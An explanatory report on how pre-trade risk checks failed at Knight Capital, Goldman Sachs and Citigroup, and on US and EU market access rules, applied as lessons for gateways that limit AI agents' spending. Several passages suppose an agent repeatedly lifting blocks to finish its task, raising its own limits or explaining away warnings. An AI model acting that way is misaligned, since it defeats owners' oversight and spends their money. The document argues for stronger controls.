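Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74 stocks, which it would have to buy back. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market*, so Knight had to close almost all of these positions itself. Knight first put the loss at about $440 million, in a statement printed in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). Knight Capital Group (2012) raised this to $461.1 million in its third-quarter results.

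### The missing checks

Knight had filters for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that executed customers' orders internally. All of these came before SMARS. The 212 customer orders were genuine, so they passed the filters, and the mistake arose afterwards.

The SEC found these gaps:

| What Knight lacked | What happened as a result |
|---|---|
| A comparison of orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it | Millions of child orders went out for 212 parents |
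| A procedure to halt SMARS when it behaved abnormally | SMARS kept sending orders while staff looked for the fault |
| Firm-wide capital thresholds that blocked orders automatically | The position grew to $6.65 billion |
| Open orders in the trading groups' position limits | The limits covered only part of the firm's exposure |
| A second person's check of new code in SMARS | Nobody saw that one server still had the old code |
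| Guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | Technicians tried to repair SMARS while it was trading |

Of these, the comparison at the router's exit would have worked best against this fault. For each parent order, a separate program would add up the shares in its child orders and refuse any child order that took the total above the parent's size. It would not need a dollar limit or any knowledge of Power Peg, but it would have to keep its own count, because the router's count had failed.

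Knight also had a price filter in SMARS that stopped child orders from buying at more than 9.5% above the best offer, or selling at more than 9.5% below the best bid, quoted when the parent order arrived. But the filter did not apply to orders that Knight received before the opening for the exchange's opening auction, including the 212 orders. Even a filter that covered them would have stopped only part of the trading. The SEC found that the price moved by more than 10%, with Knight doing over half the trading, in 37 of the 154 stocks involved.

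The trade sizes would not have looked suspicious either. The average execution was about 100 shares, worth around $1,700. Spread evenly over 154 stocks, the executions came to about ten per stock per second. If each came from a separate order, a duplicate filter that allowed 50 identical orders a second would have let them all through. A filter that counted orders over a minute would have had a better chance of catching them, because the total would have been nearly 600 per stock.

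An AI agent's gateway could have the same gap if it is in the wrong place. Suppose the dental practice's gateway approves one order for gloves and passes it to a connector, a small program that talks to the supplier's website. If the connector malfunctions and submits the order 480 times, the gateway's limits have no effect, because it approved only one. The last check has to come after every component that can repeat or create an action.

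Comparing outgoing orders with the original instruction is harder for agents, though. Each of Knight's parent orders specified a stock and a quantity. An instruction such as "keep us supplied with gloves" specifies neither, so the gateway would have nothing exact to compare the agent's orders with unless the owner also approved a quantity.

### The $2 million limit on the 33 Account

When Knight's systems received an execution that they could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order, they put the shares into a holding account called the 33 Account. Knight had given this account a gross position limit of $2 million, which the accident broke almost at once. A gross limit adds long and short positions together instead of letting them cancel out.

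Power Peg's extra trades went into the 33 Account because they belonged to orders that were already filled, and senior staff saw a large position building up there at the market open. The orders continued because Knight had not connected the account's position limit to the software that sent its orders, so the limit was only a figure that staff could compare with the position.

Knight's staff watched positions on a tool called PMON, which showed trades after they had taken place. PMON did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and on busy days its figures were late and inaccurate. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

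In the terms of the market access rule, Knight had neither a hard block nor a warning. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but Knight had not applied such limits to the whole firm.

Knight's $2 million limit was sensible because a holding account for unmatched trades should be nearly empty. The limit left room for ordinary errors, and anything far above it was a sign of trouble. The owner of an AI agent could set a similarly low limit on payments that match no approved purchase. But if that limit appeared only on a dashboard, it would depend on someone watching it, as Knight's did.

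### When a connected limit would have stopped the orders

Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions, long and short together, in about 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the positions grew at a steady rate, the calculation used earlier for the SEC's runaway algorithm gives the times in the table.

The last column of the table gives a rough loss for each limit. It applies Knight's loss rate, about 7% of its final position, to the smaller positions.

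| Limit on gross position | Time to block | Rough loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $30 million | 12 seconds | $2.1 million |
| $100 million | 40 seconds | $7 million |
| $300 million | 2 minutes | $21 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 40 seconds | $70 million |

The $300 million row is based on Knight's finances. Brokers must hold a minimum of liquid capital, and Knight's main US broker had more than $300 million above its minimum on 6 August, five days after the accident, according to a company filing that Mondo Visione excerpted. A limit of that size would have been loose for a holding account, but it would have cut the loss by about 95%. The estimated losses for the small limits are probably too high, because Knight's own trading moved prices against it, and a smaller position would have moved them less.

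The rate was not uniform. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it in the third, and peaked at 9:58 at six times the average. These figures include everyone's trading, but they suggest that Knight's position grew slowly at first, so most of the limits would have taken longer to trip than the table shows. A $30 million limit would still allow $30 million of trades, whether they took 12 seconds or two minutes.

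A limit on Knight's net position would have worked badly because its long and short positions nearly cancelled out, leaving a net of only about $350 million. If the net position had grown at a steady rate, a $300 million limit would have tripped after about 39 minutes, and a $500 million limit would never have tripped.

### What the limit would have let through

If a $100 million limit had been connected to the order flow, Knight would still have had $100 million of unwanted positions to unwind, spread over many stocks, and perhaps open orders at the venues. If the limit had been based on figures from a slow tool like PMON, each ten seconds of delay would have added about $25 million to those positions.

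A firm-wide limit would have had to be far higher than $2 million, because Knight handled about a tenth of US share trading and needed to hold much larger positions in normal business. The low limit on the 33 Account could have tripped in under a second, but Knight could not have told from the account which system was at fault. It would have had to choose in advance whether to block SMARS alone or all of its orders. Blocking all orders would have cut off its customers because of one faulty router.

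Other investors would also have felt some of the effects. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) found that, among stocks in which the firm built up large positions, prices rose by about 4% in those it was buying and fell by about 4% in those it was selling. Prices took a day to return to normal, and large investors' trading costs stayed higher for more than a week. A limit would have reduced this harm, but the firm's capital is a poor guide to how much trading a small stock can absorb, so each stock would need its own limit.

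Knight could resell its shares, and Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount. An AI agent's mistakes are often harder to reverse. If an agent pays a fraudulent supplier or buys nonrefundable tickets, the loss may equal the full limit, so the owner would need a lower limit than a broker with the same amount of money.

### How the gap survived a year of reviews

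Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls before the rule's first deadline in July 2011 and concluded that they complied. It mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or whether PMON could block an order. Later reviews left out the same questions.

In October 2011, after a weekend test of Knight's disaster recovery, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticized these fixes as too narrow because they dealt with one system's error and did not address whether Knight could stop erroneous orders from its other systems.

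In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate that the rule requires, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake but still treated it as a violation. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, and all of them believed that Knight was in compliance. The certificate made senior people responsible, as the SEC had wanted, but it did not lead any of them to discover that the capital limits were unconnected.

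In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, accept a censure and have an independent consultant review its software and controls. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* noted that exchanges had already enforced the rule. Nasdaq had settled with the broker Jefferies in December 2011, and the Chicago Board Options Exchange with Woodmere Trading in September 2012.

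The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Pfeifer (2013) wrote in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* that the losses had pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. The Chicago trading firm Getco then acquired it. Knight had always had a strong financial reason to connect its limits, so a larger fine would probably have added little incentive. A test would have been more useful. In a test system, Knight could have made SMARS send more shares than a parent order called for and checked whether anything blocked them. An agent gateway's operator could do the same with a test agent that keeps trying to spend after it reaches its limit.

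## Goldman Sachs 2013 and Citigroup 2022: checks that staff lifted or overrode

Knight Capital's position limit could not stop its orders because the two were not connected. Goldman Sachs in 2013 and Citigroup's London broker in 2022 did have checks in the path of their orders. Some of those checks triggered as intended, but employees lifted the blocks or clicked past the warnings. Neither accident involved an AI agent, so any lesson for agents is an inference.

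### Goldman's $1 options orders

An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, and one contract usually covers 100 shares. Goldman ran a matching engine, a program that compared its customers' options orders with trades Goldman itself was willing to make, called axes. When an order matched an axe, the engine sent the pair to an exchange. Axes were supposed to stay inside the engine until a matching customer order arrived, according to SEC Actions' legal summary of the case, *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*.

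On 20 August 2013, after Goldman had introduced new software for this matching, a configuration error turned thousands of axes into live orders, all priced at $1. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to the options exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began. Goldman stopped creating the orders before the opening and started to cancel those it had sent, but did not finish in time. About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the opening.

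Goldman lost $38 million and could have lost $500 million, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). The larger loss would have been about $333 a contract. A firm that pays $1 a share for a worthless option loses only $100 a contract, so many of the orders were probably offers to sell options worth far more than $1 a share.

### The blocks that staff lifted

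Goldman's price filter for these orders accepted a wider range of prices before the opening than during regular hours. The SEC found that a range similar to the regular-hours one would have caught thousands of the $1 orders.

Goldman also had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing options messages once they exceeded a certain rate. The breakers tripped, and Goldman's control staff lifted them repeatedly before the opening and for two minutes after it. The SEC said one employee lifted several of the blocks. It found that Goldman had not properly distributed its policies on the breakers and that the employees responsible for the breakers did not fully understand them.

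This suggests confusion rather than a decision to accept the risk. A breaker that counts messages shows only that there are too many, and a burst can be legitimate. Employees whose job is to keep orders flowing might easily mistake the block for a technical fault. They would have had to look at the orders themselves to tell the difference, and thousands of options all priced at $1 would have been hard to miss.

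A hard block is only a warning to someone who has permission to lift it, so its strength depends on what that person knows and wants. Goldman almost certainly needed someone with that permission, because a circuit breaker that nobody could lift would sometimes cut off genuine customers. But it could have required a second employee to review the blocked orders and approve their release. The market access rule's requirement of "direct and exclusive control" did not prevent the release, because Goldman's own staff lifted the breakers.

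An AI agent with permission to lift blocks would probably be worse than a confused employee. It could lift a block within seconds each time one fired, and its instructions to complete a task would give it a reason to. The safer gateway design gives the agent no command for lifting a block and sends the request to the owner instead. The owner would need to see the blocked action as well as the name of the limit, because the owner of a dental practice would learn very little from "Message rate exceeded" but could recognize the problem from "480 orders for the same gloves".

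### A capital limit that could not stop anything

The SEC also found a failure at Goldman unrelated to the $1 orders. Goldman calculated how much of its capital limit it had used only once every 30 minutes, and it had no automatic way to shut off orders when it exceeded the limit. For several months the calculation also left out some business units.

A half-hourly calculation is far too slow for a runaway algorithm. Knight built up its positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that rate a firm could add $4.5 billion between calculations.

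### Trades that the exchanges cancelled

The exchanges limited Goldman's loss more than its own checks did. They cancelled many of the contracts and adjusted the prices of others under their rules on "clearly erroneous" trades. About 80% of the erroneous contracts on the New York Stock Exchange's two options platforms were void within a week, according to an unnamed source in Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013). *Ripple! Goldman Algo vs. Knight Algo* (2013), posted on the brokerage Themis Trading's blog two days after the accident, contrasted Goldman with Knight, whose trades had mostly stood.

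In June 2015 Goldman agreed to a $7 million penalty and a censure, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also criticized Goldman's written policies on software changes, which left out precautions that would probably have prevented the error.

An agent's owner should not count on a similar rescue from a shop.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a client asked Citigroup's London broker to sell futures on a world stock index. A trader planned to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of the bank's resulting position. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, traces the orders from the trader's screen to the exchange. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the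 soundness of large banks, also covers the previous four years.

The trader used an order entry system called PTE, which accepts either a basket's value in dollars or a number of units of a stock index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE created orders to sell 349 stocks for a total of $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

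A second fault hid the first. The trader checked a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index's price. Because the outside source of that price was not working, PTE used -1 instead and displayed -58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

The trader sent the basket on to CitiSmart, Citigroup's electronic trading system. The table follows the orders through the two systems.

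| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in PTE stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| PTE sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart did not accept | 7 | $7 billion |
| Execution algorithm received | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade at the end | 42 | $24.6 billion |
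| Algorithm sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The last three values add up to the $189 billion that the algorithm received. The FCA says Citigroup's controls stopped another $255 billion before it reached the algorithm. That figure combines the $248 billion stopped by hard blocks and the $7 billion that CitiSmart did not accept because of missing data and closed markets.

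Citigroup lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. Both notices say only that the sales coincided with the fall, but the selling covered 13 countries, and British traders were on holiday.

The FCA fined the broker £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling early. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA on the case.

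### 711 warnings in one window

At 08:56 a window headed "Trade Limit Warning" opened on the trader's screen. It listed 711 messages: 65 for hard blocks and 646 warnings that the trader could override. Some orders presumably broke both hard limits, since PTE blocked only 58 orders. The window displayed 18 lines at a time, so the trader could see 2.5% of the list without scrolling.

The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" in the window without reading further, and chose to override. PTE cancelled the 58 orders with hard blocks, worth $248 billion, and let the rest continue despite the 646 warnings.

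One warning, which fired for any basket worth more than $100 million, should have revealed the whole mistake. But the price source was down, so PTE could not calculate the basket's value. The message at the bottom of the list instead read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" (wave notional is a basket's total value). A check could refuse an order until its missing data returns, but PTE let traders dismiss this message like the others.

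After the long list, PTE opened a "Final Trade Confirmation" window with only a few figures, including the 291 remaining orders and their total value of about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", perhaps regarding the confirmation as a formality after seeing the expected 58 million on the previous screen. A clearer warning than the list would have helped, but the confirmation was fairly clear and did not stop the trader either.

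An AI agent could read all 711 lines of warnings in seconds without getting bored, and it might notice that $196 billion is an odd total for a $58 million sale. But if the agent had misunderstood the original instruction, it would judge the warnings by the same misunderstanding and could explain each one away. Warnings therefore work best when they go to a person or program that did not make the order, such as the owner or a separate program that holds the original instruction.

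Passing every warning to the owner would just give the owner the trader's problem. An owner who receives dozens of requests a day will learn to approve them. A single message comparing the order with usual spending would be better. If the dental practice's agent made an error proportionally as large as the trader's, the message would read: "You usually spend $180 on gloves, and this order is for about $1.4 million."

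### How overriding became routine

Nearly two years earlier, in August 2020, Citigroup's own auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had good reasons for overriding the warnings in PTE. They warned that erroneous orders might go through as a result and disrupt the market.

In November 2020 a trader on the same London desk sent a $12.5 million basket to CitiSmart and got the same kind of window, this time with a warning that the orders had price limits. The trader closed it and sent the orders. The trader later said that traders frequently saw the window because of problems with market data and price limits. The warning was accurate, because a software update had wrongly put price limits on the basket. The loss was minor, but the case shows how people who see many false alarms learn to ignore accurate warnings.

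Some traders could also change the limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum order size in a system that quotes prices to clients, including 31 increases. Citigroup's policy required a risk committee to approve such changes, but the traders, like the Goldman staff who could change checks, did not know the rules.

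In January 2021 Citigroup's business staff asked its programmers to remove some checks from the router that sent orders to exchanges, because CitiSmart already ran the same checks earlier. A software bug caused the change to switch off the router's filter for duplicate orders as well, and nobody noticed for four months. In May 2021 the router generated about 600 orders a second for one stock, and over a million in all, before staff cancelled the parent order. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup's monitoring staff, who had received no alerts because the filter that would have produced them was off.

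An agent gateway could have the same problem. If someone turns off its duplicate filter for an afternoon to send club invitations, the lack of alerts afterwards will look like good behavior. The gateway would need to report that the filter is off, preferably until someone turns it back on.

### A limit of $2 billion per stock

The hard limits in PTE were $2 billion and 200 million shares for each stock in a basket. The intended basket would have averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the dollar limit was about 12,000 times that amount. The erroneous orders averaged $1.3 billion each, still below the limit, which is why most of them passed. With a limit this loose, the dental practice's agent could place a single order for more than $2 million of gloves.

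Citigroup's London desk also had no hard limit on the total value of a basket. The equivalent New York desk had introduced one in May 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. Both regulators concluded that such a limit would have stopped the entire basket. But $4 billion was about 70 times the $58 million basket the trader meant to sell. If the trader had typed $580 million, the order would have passed the $4 billion block and depended on the $100 million warning.

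Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup had given London the $4 billion basket limit and cut the limit per stock to $250 million. The basket limit matters more because, with only the lower limit per stock, the 291 orders that passed the original hard blocks could still have added up to as much as $73 billion, the same problem as with the five trading venues.

Citigroup already had a hard block based on trading volume instead of dollar value. It stopped any order for more than 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it covered only orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that the block would have stopped every order in the basket if it had covered them, so each order was for nearly a full day's average trading in its stock, or more.

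CitiSmart suspended an order if the stock's price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived. Staff raised the permitted move from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the new limit until after the accident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight of the 284 orders. The regulators concluded that CitiSmart would have sold less at 5%.

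A gateway could set an agent's limit as a multiple of its past orders, which would work for both a steel company and a family. A limit of five times the usual order would catch gross errors and allow for some variation. But the gateway should not update this limit from the agent's recent behavior without the owner's approval, or an agent that gradually spends more would raise its own limit. Temporary increases should expire automatically.

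### Fourteen minutes of selling

The trader had chosen a strategy that aims for the average price of the day's trades, so CitiSmart's algorithm divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 13 minutes and 50 seconds before the trader cancelled, or about $100 million a minute. That was less than 1% of the $189 billion total. The suspensions also helped limit the amount sold.

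The delay was useful only because somebody eventually noticed. Citigroup had staff whose job was to do so, but the trader got there first.

| Time on 2 May | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors internal orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the warnings |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | CitiSmart issues 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million |
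| 09:07 | The trader checks a risk screen and sees an unexpected, growing short position |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the orders |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk |
| About four hours later | That team follows up, having had no reply |

The covering desk normally looked after outside clients' orders. It escalated none of the 284 alerts, although they were all linked to one trader. When prices fell, it called the firm's other trading desks and checked the newswires to find the cause. The second team watched for disorderly markets, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders.

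At the average pace of selling, each minute of delay added $100 million of unwanted sales. About $200 million would have been sold if the covering desk had stopped the orders two minutes after the alerts, and about $3.5 billion if nobody had acted until the second team's email.

An AI agent might have monitored Citigroup's orders better than the staff did. It could have read the 284 alerts in a few seconds, seen that they came from one person and cancelled the orders. This is speculation, and such a monitor would make mistakes of its own. But wrongly cancelling an order usually does less harm than wrongly releasing one, so an agent could safely have the power to stop orders without the power to restart them. Citigroup's monitoring desk had authority to send suspended orders back to the market.

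Slicing can also limit what a runaway agent does outside finance, if the action can be split into parts. An agent ordering a year's supply of gloves could schedule weekly deliveries with a right to cancel, so the practice would see the first delivery before paying for the rest. An agent deleting 10,000 files could be limited to ten a minute. A single email can't be split, so the gateway would have to hold it for a few minutes while someone checked it.

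## What the US rule changed, and where the EU and the CFTC put the same duty

Knight, Goldman and Citigroup are known cases because their checks failed. Accidents that checks prevent rarely become public, so these three cases cannot show how well the market access rule works overall. Economists have measured the rule's effect on ordinary trading costs, and FINRA's examiners report the faults they find in brokers' checks. Regulators in the EU and in US futures markets have given similar duties to other firms.

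### Trading costs after November 2011

On 30 November 2011 brokers had to start enforcing credit and capital thresholds. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, used that date to measure the effect of the checks. They followed 120 US stocks, a third each from large, medium and small companies, from October 2011 to January 2012. For each aspect of trading they estimated an equation of this form:

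measure = the stock's usual level + time trend + b × after + effects of price, volatility and turnover

"After" is 0 before the thresholds applied and 1 afterward, so b is the estimated change. The table shows the main results from the *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"*, and spreads are percentages of the share price.

| Measure | Average | Change after 30 November |
|---|---|---|
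| Quotes per day | | Down about 24% |
| Trades per day | | Down about 15% |
| Effective spread | 0.067% | Down 0.004 percentage points |
| Price impact after 5 seconds | 0.037% | Down 0.005 percentage points |
| Realized spread after 5 seconds | 0.031% | No significant change |

The effective spread measures the cost of trading immediately by comparing the price of a trade with the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. Part of this cost is price impact, which is how far the market then moves against the firm whose quote the trader accepted. That firm keeps the rest, called the realized spread.

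The credit checks slowed the orders of fast traders who trade against old prices. They probably slowed cancellations less, because a cancellation adds no exposure. On Nasdaq, the share of trades that hit a new quote within roughly 100 to 200 microseconds fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that took more than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. Quoting firms also reacted faster to trades on other exchanges. They lost less to fast traders, and competition led them to pass the whole gain on to their trading partners through better prices.

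The effective spread on $10,000 of shares averaged about $6.70 and fell by about 40 cents, or about 6%, which is a small gain. An earlier paper on the naked access ban found a larger fall of 9.6%, according to Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013). The earlier paper seems to be a draft of the same research, so the estimate probably depends on the method.

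The American Bar Association had warned the SEC that some small firms' algorithms would stop working, and the SEC had accepted that trading might fall. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the checks drove some strategies that relied on speed out of the market. But the average cost of a trade fell, so not everyone was worse off.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

All US brokers had to comply on the same date, so no similar group of US stocks stayed under the old conditions. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to rule out other causes in several ways. One was to run the same test around 30 November 2012, when no rule changed. They found no significant effect, so the end of the year is unlikely to explain the result.

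They also matched the 80 small and medium US stocks with 80 Canadian stocks that did not trade in the United States.

| | 80 US stocks | 80 Canadian stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in quotes per stock per day | Down 18,514 | Up 3,410 |
| Average estimated spread | 0.80% | 0.68% |
| Change in estimated spread | Down 0.26 percentage points | Down 0.09 percentage points |

These spreads are much larger than those in the first table because the Canadian data allowed only a rough estimate from daily prices. Canadian spreads fell by about a third as much as American ones, which suggests that some of the US improvement would have happened anyway. The comparison also leaves out the largest US companies, for which the researchers could not find good Canadian matches.

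Price impact did not fall in July 2011, when the filters for price, size and duplicates took effect. This is harder to explain, because every stock order then had to pass some check, which should have ended naked access. Perhaps most firms already had simple filters. A-Team Insight's *Not Much Ado About …*, written on the day of the July deadline, noted the lack of fanfare and took it as a sign that most firms had found a way to comply. Credit thresholds required more work, since a broker has to keep a running total of each customer's exposure. If this explanation is right, the study measured the effect of adding up exposure, and the effect of ending naked access may have been much smaller.

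The lower trading costs would not carry over to AI agents outside financial markets. They arose because fast traders had been profiting at other traders' expense, and a gateway that slows down a dental practice's agent will not lower the price of the gloves it orders. The study also did not measure accidents.

### The delay that checks add

Filtered sponsored access had a total delay of about 660 microseconds, according to Lee's industry averages from around 2009. Network connections took about 450 microseconds, the broker's checks 125, and exchange gateways 85. The checks therefore caused about a fifth of the delay.

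Vendors have claimed far shorter times. Lime Brokerage said its service for Rule 15c3-5 added less than 250 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in each direction, according to A-Team Insight's *Lime Brokerage Rolls LimeDirect Pre-Trade Risk; Minimises Latency, Shuns FPGA Technology*. A product for the London Stock Exchange, which ran on a chip that engineers can configure for a single task, checked quantity, value and price in less than half a microsecond, according to WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE*.

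Half a microsecond would be 250 times faster than Lee's average, but these figures come from the companies selling the systems. They are also hard to reconcile with Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, in which reaction times for some trades rose from under 200 microseconds to over 900. Brokers may have been using slower systems in 2011, or the fastest firms may have left the market. Either way, waiting for a person's approval would slow an AI agent far more than any of these delays.

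### What FINRA's examiners still find

FINRA publishes a yearly report on what its examiners see at brokers. In the 2026 edition, more than 14 years after the rule took full effect, FINRA listed brokers that set their limits too high for their type of business and brokers that could not document why a limit was reasonable. Some had no procedure for approving intraday changes to credit limits or for ensuring that temporary increases were reversed.

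Other findings resemble earlier accidents. Some brokers left certain order types out of their price filters, as Knight had done with orders for the opening auction. Some ran several separate risk systems and never combined the results, so they could miss a customer sending too many messages through different connections. Others had no list of the systems they covered in their yearly review.

Most of these findings were already in the 2025 edition, but FINRA widened several of them.

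| Fault | FINRA, 2025 | FINRA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks missing | On alternative trading systems | On exchanges and alternative trading systems |
| Thresholds missing | Capital | Capital and credit |
| Example of orders left out of price filters | Orders for the closing auction with a price limit | Also market makers' orders whose prices follow the market |
| Venue sets the broker's limits on its own | For bonds, on alternative trading systems | For any orders, on exchanges as well |

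The last row describes a breach of the requirement for direct and exclusive control. A broker that lets an exchange set its limits may not know what they are or how they work. The wider wording could mean that examiners found the faults in more places, or only that FINRA described them more fully.

FINRA also lists practices it considers effective, including choosing a backup source of prices so that a filter still works if the main source fails. Citigroup's $100 million warning had no backup price, so it could not calculate the basket's value. FINRA also suggests that a supervisor review the reasons staff give for releasing orders after a warning, and that brokers test whether their hard blocks trigger.

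FINRA's reports do not show how common the faults are. FINRA describes the reports as summaries of noteworthy findings, and the sections on market access do not give the number of brokers examined or the number at fault. The reports are good evidence that faults continue under a mandatory rule with regular examinations, but they cannot show whether brokers' checks have improved since 2012.

They cannot show how many accidents the rule has prevented, either. A missing check causes no loss on most days, and a working check that rejects a mistake leaves only an entry in the broker's records. Counting disasters does not help much, because there are few of them and nobody knows how many would have happened without the rule. Citigroup's is a rare case in which regulators published how much the checks stopped. Hard blocks rejected $248 billion of orders, though the trader might have cancelled those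 orders before most of them traded.

Regulators could avoid this gap with AI agents if they required gateway operators to report refusals from the start. The total would not be enough, because a gateway that refused many legitimate actions would look effective. Operators would also have to ask owners, at least for a sample of refusals, whether the refusal was a mistake.

### The EU's rules for the trading firm

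The SEC's rule puts the main checks on the broker with market access. A trading firm that is not a broker has no duty under the rule to check its own orders. The EU extends the duty to investment firms that trade by algorithm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires these firms to have pre-trade controls, monitor trading in real time and run further controls after each trade.

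The regulation also has a chapter for firms that provide direct electronic access, the EU's term for letting clients send orders to a venue through the firm. A client's order may therefore pass the client's own checks and then those of the firm that provides the access. The European Commission explained in the regulation's introduction that different types of risk need different types of control. For example, a pre-trade check handles a bad order, while real-time alerts can detect signs of disorderly trading that no single order would reveal.

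RTS 6 also requires a kill switch. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its open orders at every venue it is connected to, including orders from individual traders and trading desks.

The credit threshold in the SEC's rule rejects new orders but does not cancel those already waiting at a venue. A kill switch would let the firm withdraw those orders if someone used it in time.

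The delay before someone uses a kill switch can be expensive. Knight built up positions at an average of about $150 million a minute, so a kill switch used after ten minutes would have left it with about $1.5 billion. A connected limit of $30 million would have stopped it after about 12 seconds. At Citigroup, the cancellation came three and a half minutes after the trader first looked at the unexpected position, which allowed about $350 million of sales at the average pace. A kill switch is therefore a good backup for an automatic limit, but it is too slow to replace one.

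A kill switch would be less powerful outside finance, because exchanges routinely accept cancellations of unfilled orders, while a shop may refuse to cancel an order it has already packed. An agent's kill switch could reliably stop new actions and anything still waiting at the gateway. Cancelling anything already sent would depend on each supplier's terms, which is a reason to hold large orders for a while before sending them.

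### The EU's rules for venues

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a companion regulation known as RTS 7, requires trading venues to have policies on their own checks, on the checks their members need before they can trade, and on their members' kill switches. The policies must also cover when a venue may suspend a member's access and when it may cancel orders or trades.

| Firm | US rule for stocks and options | EU rules |
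|---|---|---|
| Trading firm using algorithms | No checks of its own required unless it is a broker with market access | Own checks, monitoring and kill switch |
| Firm that gives clients access | All the main checks on clients' orders | Duties for clients' orders as well as its own |
| Venue | May offer checks, but the broker stays responsible | Own checks and policies on suspending members |

The advantage of the EU's approach is that a mistake has to get past more than one firm. If Knight's router had faced a venue that automatically suspended members for abnormal trading, the exchange would not have needed to telephone Knight. The disadvantage is that each firm may rely on the others. FINRA found brokers leaving their limits to an exchange even under a rule that forbids it.

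A large error can also pass through several layers of checks if every layer has generous limits. Citigroup's London broker sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake even though the UK had kept the text of RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

For AI agents, the EU's model would place duties on the gateway, the company that runs the agent, and the shop or service that receives the request. The shop could check for absurd quantities, but to suspend a runaway agent it would have to be able to tell that the requests came from the same owner, whereas a stock exchange always knows which member sent an order.

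### Closer supervision in the EU in 2026

On 26 February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing for the national authorities that enforce these rules. ESMA (2026) said supervisors had taken different approaches to pre-trade controls, governance, testing and the outsourcing of trading systems. The briefing also briefly discusses AI in trading.

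It followed a 2024 EU-wide review prompted by the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, according to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*. That crash happened on the day of Citigroup's basket. The review looked at how well firms had set up their pre-trade controls and whether national authorities needed more guidance.

ESMA's briefing is not binding, though Deloitte expects it to influence supervision heavily. It clarifies definitions and includes templates for supervisors, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The need for it suggests that the EU has a problem similar to the one FINRA describes in the United States, which is that a rule can require a check without settling how strict the check should be. Firms in different countries may therefore face different standards under the same text.

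### The CFTC's detailed proposal and broad principles

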